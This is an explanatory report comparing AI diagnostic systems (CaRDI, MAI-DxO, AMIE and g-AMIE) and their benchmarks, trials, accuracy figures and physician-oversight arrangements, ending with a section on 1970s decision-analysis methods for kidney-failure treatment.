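Suppose 100 patients have each answered three questions, and the bound is too low for 10 of them. The guarantee holds for the group as a whole. If the program stops the interview for the 40 patients who appear lowest-risk, and 8 of the 10 failures are among them, the bound fails for 20% of the patients diagnosed at that point. The other 60, for whom the bound usually holds, continue.

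A second problem is that Zhou and colleagues calculated the corrections after random questions, whereas CaRDI chooses its questions to reduce the estimated loss. Its probabilities may contain different errors after three chosen questions than after three random ones. The held-out cases are then no longer similar to the new cases in the way the guarantee requires, even if all the patients come from the same population.

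The failure rate was 6.87% on these DDXPlus cases, so neither problem pushed it above 10%, but this doesn't guarantee the same rate for other patients. One solution would be to fix the rules for asking and stopping, run them on a new set of held-out cases, and calculate a correction from the losses at the points where the program stopped. The correction would apply to the program's real stopping points if later patients resembled the new set. The clinic would have to report the corrected bound without feeding it back into the search, because using it there would change when the program stops. The clinic would also need a reference differential for every held-out patient, which DDXPlus provides but ordinary medical records may not.

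## MAI-DxO: a language model that estimates the probabilities itself

In Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a language model proposes the possible diseases, ranks them, chooses the questions and tests, and decides when a diagnosis is certain enough to give. Unlike MoBayes and CaRDI, the system isn't limited to the diseases in a table. Nori, Daswani and colleagues introduced it in a June 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, along with a test for it, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The researchers included Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Pathfinder in the 1980s.

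### Turning published cases into interviews

SDBench uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. In these articles, experts reason through a difficult case whose diagnosis other doctors have already established. A program that reads the whole article has an easier task than a doctor, because somebody has already picked out the relevant tests. SDBench therefore gives the doctor or program only two or three sentences at the start. In one case, these describe a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which have not improved with antibiotics. The doctor or program can then ask questions or order tests, and the case ends when they give a diagnosis.

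A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, not a vague one such as "blood work", and does not interpret results.

Many requests were for details that the article did not record. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this revealed what the original doctors had not investigated. Nori and colleagues changed the gatekeeper so that it invented a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

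A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's care would be largely the same. A score of 3 counts as wrong, although the answer is in the right general category of disease. Physicians checked 112 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they found too strict.

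SDBench also estimates the cost of each investigation. It charges $300 for a visit, which covers all the questions up to the next test order, and takes the price of each test from a large US health system's 2023 price list. This discourages a program from ordering every available scan. The estimate leaves out pain, delay and the risk of the procedure.

### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors, but a single language model plays every member.

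| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Rank the three most likely diseases by probability and update them "in a Bayesian manner" after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Look for evidence against the leading disease and propose tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggest cheaper equivalents and veto expensive tests that would reveal little |
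| Dr. Checklist | Check that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After these roles debate in writing, the system asks up to five questions, orders up to three tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, commits to a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues do not state the threshold. In their sample case, a further prompt then asks the model whether it is quite sure and invites it to order more tests.

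The patient in that case is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans show thickened tissue around the kidneys, aorta and heart. After three rounds of questions, the panel's first-ranked diagnosis is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can affect many organs. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the tissues, is second, and lymphoma is third. The panel orders an inexpensive blood test for the antibody IgG4. The level is normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moves to first and IgG4-related disease drops to third. A biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test then support Erdheim-Chester disease, which is the correct diagnosis.

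### Probabilities written as text

No part of MAI-DxO multiplies a prior by a likelihood, although the process resembles Bayesian updating. A language model produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned in training. If Dr. Hypothesis writes that a disease has a 60% probability, the model has generated "60%" the same way it generated the disease's name. The instruction to update "in a Bayesian manner" may improve what the model writes, but it doesn't add a calculation. Even if the model wrote out Bayes' rule, it would have to supply the priors and likelihoods itself.

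To check the update in the sample case, a clinician would need the starting probability of each disease and how often IgG4 is normal in patients who have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that IgG4-related disease started at 50%, Erdheim-Chester disease at 30% and lymphoma at 20%, and that IgG4 is normal in 30% of patients with IgG4-related disease and 95% of patients with either of the others. Bayes' rule would then put IgG4-related disease at 24%, Erdheim-Chester disease at 46% and lymphoma at 30%, which is the order the panel gave. If IgG4 were normal in 50% of patients with IgG4-related disease, that disease would fall only to second place, at 34%. Whether the panel's new order is right therefore depends on how often the test misses the disease. The model may have learned a reasonable figure from medical texts, but the transcript contains only ranks, with no percentages or likelihoods.

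Dr. Test-Chooser uses these rankings to choose tests, trying to separate the diseases at the top of the list. Nori and colleagues examined cases where MAI-DxO and its underlying model, OpenAI's o3, gave different answers. They concluded that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value" and ordered tests that were merely reasonable. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered exposure to a poison in hospital from the start, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

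In this example, a cheap question replaced an expensive test, but the researchers did not measure how much information the system's questions yielded. They also report no test of MAI-DxO without Dr. Hypothesis, so it is unclear how much the running list of probabilities contributes. The MoBayes trials give some reason to doubt that it helps, because a small language model did no better on AgentClinic when prompted to state and update probabilities than when just asked to reason step by step.

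Gorry's 1967 program weighed the cost of a test against the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Stewardship considers the price of a test, but no role has a figure for the harm of missing a disease. A list of the three most likely diseases can easily omit a dangerous one. In the chest-pain example, a patient with a 5% chance of acute coronary syndrome should go to emergency care, but three harmless explanations could each be more likely and fill the list.

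### The 2025 results

Nori and colleagues ran the programs on all 304 cases but tested physicians only on the 56 most recent, which had been kept hidden while the team developed the system.

| | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
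| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The preprint's main claim, that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians, comes from the version with a budget. The programs did slightly better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap between the programs and physicians.

Most of the accuracy came from o3. Without a budget, MAI-DxO solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance, but it cut the cost by 40%. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. Combining several panels improved accuracy significantly over o3 alone. This can help only if separate runs sometimes reach different diagnoses, which a fixed Bayesian table would never do with the same findings.

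On the 56 recent cases, making requests one at a time instead of in batches also cut MAI-DxO's cost from $5,084 to $3,991, while its accuracy stayed at 83.9%. Gorry's program similarly needed about half as many tests when it chose them one by one. Nori and colleagues still used batches for their main results, because patients would rather not return for one blood test after another.

### Why the physicians scored 20%

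The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years in practice, but all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. The journal chooses its cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist, but SDBench had no option to refer. A physician who recognised the general type of disease but got its cause or site wrong received a score of 3, which counted as an error.

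The physicians also worked without search engines, language models or other online sources, because a search might have turned up the published answer. In ordinary clinical work, they could look things up and ask colleagues. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The best physician reached 41% accuracy.

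The 20% therefore measures what a generalist can do alone, from memory, on cases that usually go to specialists.

### The 2026 results

*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The study addressed criticisms of the preprint by letting physicians consult reference materials and by adding 325 emergency department visits that had ended in hospital admission. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the main results.

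| | Journal cases (304) | Emergency cases (325) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO correct | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist physicians correct | 36.1% | 46.8% |

Reference materials seem to have helped the physicians, but not enough to close the gap. The Geek's *Microsoft создала ИИ-врачей, которые ставят диагнозы точнее людей. Пока только в тестах* reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the journal cases.

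The study also compared language models with and without the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives the figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Inc. Russia gives those for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Model | Cases | Short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Journal | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | Journal | 72% | almost 87% |
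| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Journal | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | Emergency | about 85% | about 85% |

On the journal cases, GPT-5 with a short prompt was 43 points more accurate than the physicians, and the panel added about four more points. On the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve accuracy with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, or significantly reduce cost with GPT-5. The results therefore mainly show how well the language models diagnose. They provide little evidence that writing down a list of probabilities, or debating it, makes a strong model better at diagnosing ordinary emergencies.

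The results on the journal cases are less clear. With a short prompt, GPT-5.5 scored seven points below the older GPT-5, but using the panel raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 points. A strong model can evidently perform well below its best with a short prompt, so the panel is still useful for newer models on difficult cases.

The cost results are hard to reconcile with the preprint. GPT-5 alone ordered tests worth about $8,400 per journal case, and the panel reduced this to roughly $5,400. IBTimes UK reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'. If both figures describe the same version of the system, the physicians' tests cost more than $10,000 per case, compared with $2,963 in the 2025 preprint. Physicians with reference materials may have ordered far more tests, or the comparison may use a cheaper version of MAI-DxO. All these costs are based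 on estimated prices, and no hospital has yet achieved the savings in practice.

### How far the cases resemble practice

None of the journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, and that good results on hard cases may not carry over to common ones. A system tuned on such cases could overestimate the probability of rare diseases in ordinary patients, much as a prior from a heart ward overestimates coronary disease elsewhere. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they include only patients whom doctors admitted, so they can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in somebody who could have gone home.

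The invented findings are another problem. In the sample case, the gatekeeper invented 12 of its 21 answers, including the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy result and the bone X-rays. It had the correct diagnosis when it wrote these answers, one of which made the wrong disease seem less likely. Nori and colleagues checked whether replies gave the diagnosis away, but that check does not measure how often a real test would have been negative or misleading. Invented results may match textbook descriptions more closely than real ones do. This could make every test look more useful than it is and raise all the scores, though it does not obviously favour physicians or programs, since both used the same gatekeeper.

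The programs may also have been trained on some of the published cases. In 2025 the researchers checked for this with the 56 recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. That check is weaker for GPT-5.5, which was released after the journal had published all the cases. Memorisation probably does not explain the results, though, because GPT-5.5 scored only 72% with a short prompt.

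Specialists and hospital teams, who usually handle such cases, did not take part in either study, so the scores do not show how MAI-DxO compares with the care these patients would normally receive. The system also worked from case files instead of interviewing patients. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) notes that another AI agent retrieved the details from existing records. Real patients may misunderstand questions or forget symptoms, and simulating these errors made MoBayes less accurate. Neither study could measure whether MAI-DxO helped patients recover sooner or avoid harm, because their treatment was already over.

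### Committing at an unknown threshold

MAI-DxO was wrong in about 51 of the 304 journal cases in the *Science* study. Whether it was overconfident depends on the probabilities it gave its diagnoses. If it committed to a diagnosis only at 95% or above and was well calibrated, it should have made about 15 errors at most. With a threshold of 80%, it could have made up to 61 errors and still been well calibrated. Without the threshold or the stated probabilities, we can't tell from its accuracy whether it was overconfident.

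Nori and colleagues report no calibration results, and no abstentions because SDBench requires a final diagnosis and provides no way to pass the case to somebody else. The preprint therefore can't show whether MAI-DxO can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. There is some reason for concern, because according to M3 Global Research, a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several remain possible.

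The preprint does not analyse the harm of wrong diagnoses either. The judge's scale would allow a rough analysis, since a score of 1 means that acting on the answer would probably harm the patient and a 3 means that it would change the tests or the outlook. Both scores count as wrong in the accuracy figures. Press accounts of the *Science* article, including those from UA.News and Inc. Russia, give accuracy and test costs but no results on calibration, abstention or harm, so it is unclear whether the article itself has any.

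### The case for doing without a table

Despite these gaps, MAI-DxO can attempt cases that a program with a fixed table can't. One of the SDBench diagnoses is low blood sugar in a newborn, caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Few designers would think to list it, and no hospital has enough patients with it to count how often each finding occurs. The Leeds program had to choose among its listed diseases even when the patient had something else, and MoBayes covers 49 diseases. MAI-DxO can consider any disease its language model has learned about, and can add one partway through an interview.

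It can also use evidence in any form. The scan report in the sample case describes thickened tissue around both kidneys, the aorta and part of the pancreas. A Bayesian program would first have to match this to a finding on its list, and would lose any detail the list had no code for. Gorry's users had the same trouble choosing between "motheaten" and "permeated" bone. A language model may also recognise that two findings overlap, such as pain on exertion and pain on climbing stairs, where naive Bayes would count the evidence twice. Nobody has tested whether MAI-DxO does this reliably.

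Nori and colleagues argue that earlier Bayesian systems never spread widely because experts had to supply so many probabilities. MAI-DxO avoids that work, and developers can replace its language model with a better one without rebuilding the rest.

The missing table is also the main objection to the design. A hospital that finds MoBayes overestimating pneumonia can look up the prior and correct it. With MAI-DxO, the hospital could add its local disease rates to the prompt, but it could only learn how much weight the model gave them by testing the system on many patients with known diagnoses.

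Badly estimated probabilities may not matter much when a doctor wants ideas about what else to consider in a difficult case. The doctor can judge each suggestion on its merits, and a rare disease that nobody had thought of is a useful suggestion even if its probability is wrong. Errors matter much more if the system decides on its own when to stop investigating, because they can make it stop too early.

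### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft has arranged to evaluate MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Press accounts from late October 2026 differ on whether the evaluation has begun. The Geek reports that it will start in the coming months, while 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, writes that it is already under way. None of the accounts gives results.

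According to Inc. Russia, patients will receive standard care from triage to discharge, and those who consent will also use MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will test the system on people who describe their own symptoms, including some who turn out to have nothing serious. But if the recommendations do not affect treatment, the study can't show whether patients do better when doctors follow them.

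Beth Israel Deaconess also supplied the records for the 325 emergency cases. A good result there would not show that the system works as well elsewhere, and the Leeds program lost much of its accuracy when it moved to other hospitals. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, nevertheless expects major deployments in 2027.

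## AMIE: an AI interview followed by a physician's decision

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) uses a language model to interview a patient by text chat and propose diagnoses. A physician or other clinician then decides what to do. In a trial with actors playing patients, a physician reviewed each case after the interview. Google later tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in 2025. A physician watched each of these interviews live, and the patient then saw a clinician as usual.

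Google first reported on AMIE in January 2024. In 149 simulated text consultations, specialist physicians rated it higher than 20 practising doctors on 28 of 32 measures, according to Fox News' *Next-gen tech outsmarts doctors with more accurate diagnoses and better bedside manner*. Google has since extended AMIE to manage illnesses over several visits.

### How AMIE chooses its questions

The version that interviewed real patients ran on Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose language model, with no additional medical training. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe five phases:

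1. AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing questions to suit the diseases it suspects and the information it lacks.
3. It asks further questions to separate the leading diseases, then summarises what it has understood so the patient can correct it.
4. It presents possible diagnoses and next steps for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
5. It answers the patient's remaining questions.

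Throughout the interview, AMIE keeps notes containing a summary of the patient, a list of possible diseases, the gaps in its information and a draft plan. It uses these notes to write its next question. If reflux and acute coronary syndrome are at the top of the list, and the notes contain nothing about exertion, AMIE will probably ask about exertion. But it does not calculate the question's information gain or value of information, or compare the question with a fixed list of alternatives.

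AMIE's notes also give each disease a probability. Like MAI-DxO, the model writes these probabilities as text. Google publishes no table of priors and likelihoods for AMIE and no posterior calculated by Bayes' rule. The patients and clinicians in the 2025 study saw the list of possible diagnoses but not the notes behind it.

### Guardrailed AMIE

In many countries, only licensed professionals may give a patient a diagnosis or treatment plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version that takes the history and leaves the diagnosis and plan for a physician to approve. The system has three separately instructed parts, called agents, which all run on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

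The dialogue agent takes a general history, draws up a provisional differential diagnosis and asks targeted questions to test it. When its confidence is "high" or it reaches a maximum number of turns, it summarises the conversation for the patient to correct.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individualised medical advice, the agent tries up to three times to rewrite it. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test, drug, referral or lifestyle change. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

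To check the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. All three agreed on about 80% of the turns, so even people find the boundary hard to draw. Judged against the labels of the two students who agreed most often, Gemini classified about 96% of the turns correctly. At roughly 13 turns per conversation, that is about one mistake every two conversations, although some would be false alarms.

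After the interview, the note agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reported (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the differential diagnosis (assessment) and the proposed next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician sees the note beside the full transcript and can edit both the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

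This arrangement could delay urgent care. The definition of advice includes referrals, so on a strict reading g-AMIE could not tell a patient to go to hospital before a physician had reviewed the case. Physicians who had used the system wanted other options, including calling an ambulance, in addition to the two it offered.

### The trial with 60 scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with a group of 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played each of 60 scripted patients three times, once for g-AMIE and once for each group. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians worked by text chat and were not allowed to give advice. They wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview. Independent physicians then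 rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Most probable diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
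| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

By the stricter measure, the guardrail may have failed in six of the 60 interviews, though none of them definitely contained advice. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one evaluator judged each interview, and given the students' disagreements, another might have counted differently.

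Each scenario came with ten "red flag" questions for detecting or ruling out serious conditions. On average, the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52% of them, and g-AMIE covered 64%, so the physicians reviewing its interviews often had no answer to a question the scenario's designers thought important. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask all ten, so these omissions do not mean the interviews were unsafe.

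Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that runs g-AMIE, also produced the diagnostic accuracy figures, so they could be biased towards its own style of answer. However, the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's differential diagnoses above those of both groups.

### What the physicians' review added

The reviewing physicians often edited the notes and considered a change clinically important in about 40% of sections. Their edits improved g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios but made it worse in 21.7%. The edits did improve follow-up recommendations. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than the clinicians', so there was more room for edits to make them worse. The physicians also had no training in this kind of review.

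The independent raters approved of the physician's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information in the remaining 6.7%. Having a physician sign off makes someone accountable for the advice, but it did not reliably improve the diagnosis in this trial.

The review was more useful for correcting false statements in the notes. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against cholecystitis. A physician can find this kind of mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected such errors, which were about as common in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's.

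Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so the trial did not measure the time saved directly. Doctors may also take longer to type a consultation than to conduct one in person, and the time saved compared with an ordinary visit is unknown. The physicians spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Physicians interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding.

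### Why the trial probably underestimates clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues warn that their study "likely underestimates clinicians' capabilities". Doctors learn to form a diagnosis while taking a history, and primary care physicians normally share their conclusions as they go. In the trial, they had to withhold all advice, communicate only by typing and follow an unfamiliar procedure without training. A language model needs no practice to follow such instructions. The results therefore don't show how these clinicians would compare with AMIE in their usual work.

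Later evidence suggests that much of the gap between AMIE and physicians in history-taking comes from the use of text chat. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports imprecise estimates from a pilot in which an automated rating was used to score history-taking. Physicians scored 57.5% by text and 77.5% by audio, while AMIE scored 78.3% in both.

Clinicians may also be better than AI at recognising danger when they can see and hear the patient. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes 120 simulated telemedicine visits with a later Google system that used live audio and video. Experienced doctors were better than the system at identifying critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations.

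### AMIE in an urgent-care clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE from April to November 2025 with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Google's parent company funded the study. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible, up to five days before their appointment. The researchers withheld its full management plan from patients and clinicians in order to assess it separately.

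Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Participants had to be existing clinic patients whose main language was English, and they received $25, later raised to $50. Of 114 patients who started an interview, 100 completed it and 98 also attended their appointment. They tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent-care patients. After 50 interviews, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the results combine two models.

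Seven physicians took turns supervising. One of them watched each chat live through screen-sharing, with camera and microphone off, and had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- somebody appeared to be at immediate risk of harm;
- the interaction caused the patient significant emotional distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

No interview met these criteria for interruption, but the supervisor spoke to the patient after each chat and could correct any mistakes. The preprint reports three such remarks. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026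 reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five clinical clarifications.

The clinicians who later saw the patients returned 60 surveys, and in 44 of these cases they had read AMIE's report beforehand. They found it helpful in 33 cases and thought it had changed what they did in 25. One clinician called it somewhat harmful and, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, feared that seeing lymphoma on the list might have made the patient anxious.

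### Agreement with later diagnoses

Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56% of cases and among its top three in 75%. The diagnosis appeared somewhere on AMIE's full list in 90% of cases, sometimes as low as seventh.

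These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and many of the clinicians who wrote the records had read AMIE's suggestions. If a suggestion influenced the clinician's diagnosis, the match would still count as agreement in the later review. Accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, although the difference could be due to chance.

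AMIE's stated probabilities did little to indicate when it was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues compared the 55 interviews in which its first diagnosis was right with the other 43. AMIE became more confident as the interview went on in both groups, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between them. Further questions improved its accuracy in the first group but left it about the same in the second. Requiring a minimum probability before AMIE commits to a diagnosis would probably do little to separate right diagnoses from wrong ones.

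The researchers also compared AMIE's differential diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians. Three physicians rated each case, and the table shows counts of their median ratings.

| | AMIE favourable | Clinicians favourable | AMIE unfavourable | Clinicians unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 81 | 90 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 81 | 92 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan: safety | 91 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
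| Plan: practicality | 92 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan: cost-effectiveness | 83 | 95 | 4 | 0 |

Only the differences in practicality and cost-effectiveness were statistically significant. This does not show that AMIE's plans were as safe as the clinicians', because a modest difference could easily go undetected in 98 cases, and the only two plans rated unfavourably for safety were AMIE's. But the clinicians had important advantages, since they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and often read AMIE's interview.

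The researchers shortened the lists and rewrote the plans in a common format to hide who had produced them. This only partly worked. The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

### What 100 interviews can show about rare harms

A study of this size can detect common problems. If one interview in 20 had required an interruption, the supervisors would almost certainly have seen at least one. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing none. The absence of interruptions in 100 interviews is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, more than 40 patients would have been affected across all 1,452 urgent visits booked at the clinic during the study.

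Interruptions are also only a rough measure of harm, because a missed cancer would not necessarily cause distress or alarm anyone during the chat. The study could not test whether AMIE recognises emergencies, because the clinic had already removed the patients thought to need emergency care and none of the participants turned out to need it. Patients knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

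The study had a single arm, in which every patient used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have struggled to tell whether AMIE was responsible if a patient had come to harm. Two patients missed their appointments after completing the chat, though neither came to harm. One could not legally have her telehealth visit because she was outside Massachusetts, and the other's symptoms had gone. Finding out whether a chatbot's reassurance leads some patients to skip appointments would require a comparison with similar patients who had not used it.

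### Which errors each kind of oversight can catch

An incomplete history is hard for a physician to detect because the transcript can be accurate and the reasoning sound. Suppose AMIE interviews the chest-pain patient from the earlier example, learns that the pain burns after meals, and never asks about exertion. The coronary probability is then 3.6%, below the 4.8% threshold for emergency care. If AMIE had asked and the patient had said yes, the probability would have been 21%.

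The meal question alone misses 20 coronary cases per 1,000 patients. Asking about exertion would have identified 16 of them. What happens to those patients depends on who reviews the interview and when.

| Oversight | Errors the physician can catch | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Distress, harmful advice and false statements, before the patient leaves | A missing question that the supervisor doesn't think of either |
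| Review after every interview | Notes that contradict the transcript, poor reasoning and unsafe plans | Whatever the patient would have said to a missing question |
| Review of flagged cases only | The same errors as review after every interview, but only in flagged cases | Any error in an unflagged case |

A live supervisor can ask about exertion while the patient is still there. The supervisor in Boston who asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency did something similar. But live supervision occupies a physician for the whole interview, in addition to the later appointment. The French telehealth company Alan uses a less demanding version for its chatbot, Mo. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation.

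A physician who reviews the case later has to notice that something is missing, then contact the patient. g-AMIE's notes help a little, because the system writes "N/A" under any standard heading for which it has no information. This would show that nobody had asked about allergies, but not that a question about exertion was missing if the section on the present illness already described the pain in detail. The Boston patients had more protection than a review of notes alone would provide, because they then saw a clinician who could retake the history and examine them.

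Reviewing only flagged cases saves the most time but depends on the system detecting the cases it is likely to get wrong. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes a question to nurse-midwives when it cannot answer. A rule like this would not flag the chest-pain patient, because the system has an answer. Nor would a rule based on the 4.8% threshold, because the patient's coronary probability is 3.6%. A rule that flagged low confidence would probably also have missed many of AMIE's wrong diagnoses in Boston, where AMIE was about as confident in its first diagnosis when it was wrong as when it was right.

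## From diagnosis to treatment: kidney failure advice, MIRA, insulin dosing and prescription renewal

The right treatment depends on how probable each disease is and how much each treatment would help or harm a patient with that disease. A clinician can therefore sometimes choose the right treatment without knowing the diagnosis, or still be unsure whether to treat after learning it. *Decision Analysis as the Basis for Computer-Aided Management of Acute Renal Failure* (Gorry, Kassirer, Essig and Schwartz, 1973) describes a program that combined these probabilities, benefits and harms to advise doctors on sudden kidney failure.

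### Treating, testing or waiting

The program considered 14 causes of kidney failure, and the right treatment for one can be dangerous for another. A dehydrated patient needs fluid, but the same fluid can build up in the lungs of a patient whose kidneys are too damaged to remove it. A blockage may need surgery, while damaged kidney tubules usually heal if doctors support the patient in the meantime.

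The first part of the program asked questions and requested simple tests to narrow down the cause. These carried almost no risk, so it could concentrate on reducing uncertainty. The second part dealt with decisions that could hurt the patient, such as whether to take a biopsy, operate or give a powerful drug. For these, specialists had to supply a value for each possible outcome as well as the probabilities:

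value of a treatment = Σ P(disease) × value of giving that treatment to a patient with the disease

value of a test = Σ P(result) × value of the best treatment after that result − harm done by the test

This program counted waiting as one of the treatments. Gorry's earlier program assigned a loss to each way of mistaking one disease for another, whereas this one assigned values to the patient's outcomes. A risky test is therefore not worth ordering just to tell apart two diseases that need the same treatment.

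Here is an example with invented figures. A patient's kidneys have failed, and the cause is either vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) or damaged tubules. Drugs that suppress the immune system help with vasculitis but only add a risk of infection if the tubules are the problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, the outcomes have these values:

| | Give the drugs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis | 70 | 30 |
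| Damaged tubules | 80 | 90 |

The drugs are worth 40 points to a patient with vasculitis and cost 10 points in a patient without it. The probability at which treating and waiting are equally good is the treatment threshold:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit) = 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

This is Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula in another form. If the choice is between giving the drugs and waiting, the doctor should give the drugs when the probability of vasculitis is above 20%.

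A kidney biopsy adds a third choice. Suppose it always identifies the cause, and its risk of bleeding costs 3 points.

| Probability of vasculitis | Give the drugs | Wait | Biopsy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5 | **87** | 86 |
| 30% | 77 | 72 | **81** |
| 80% | **72** | 42 | 71 |

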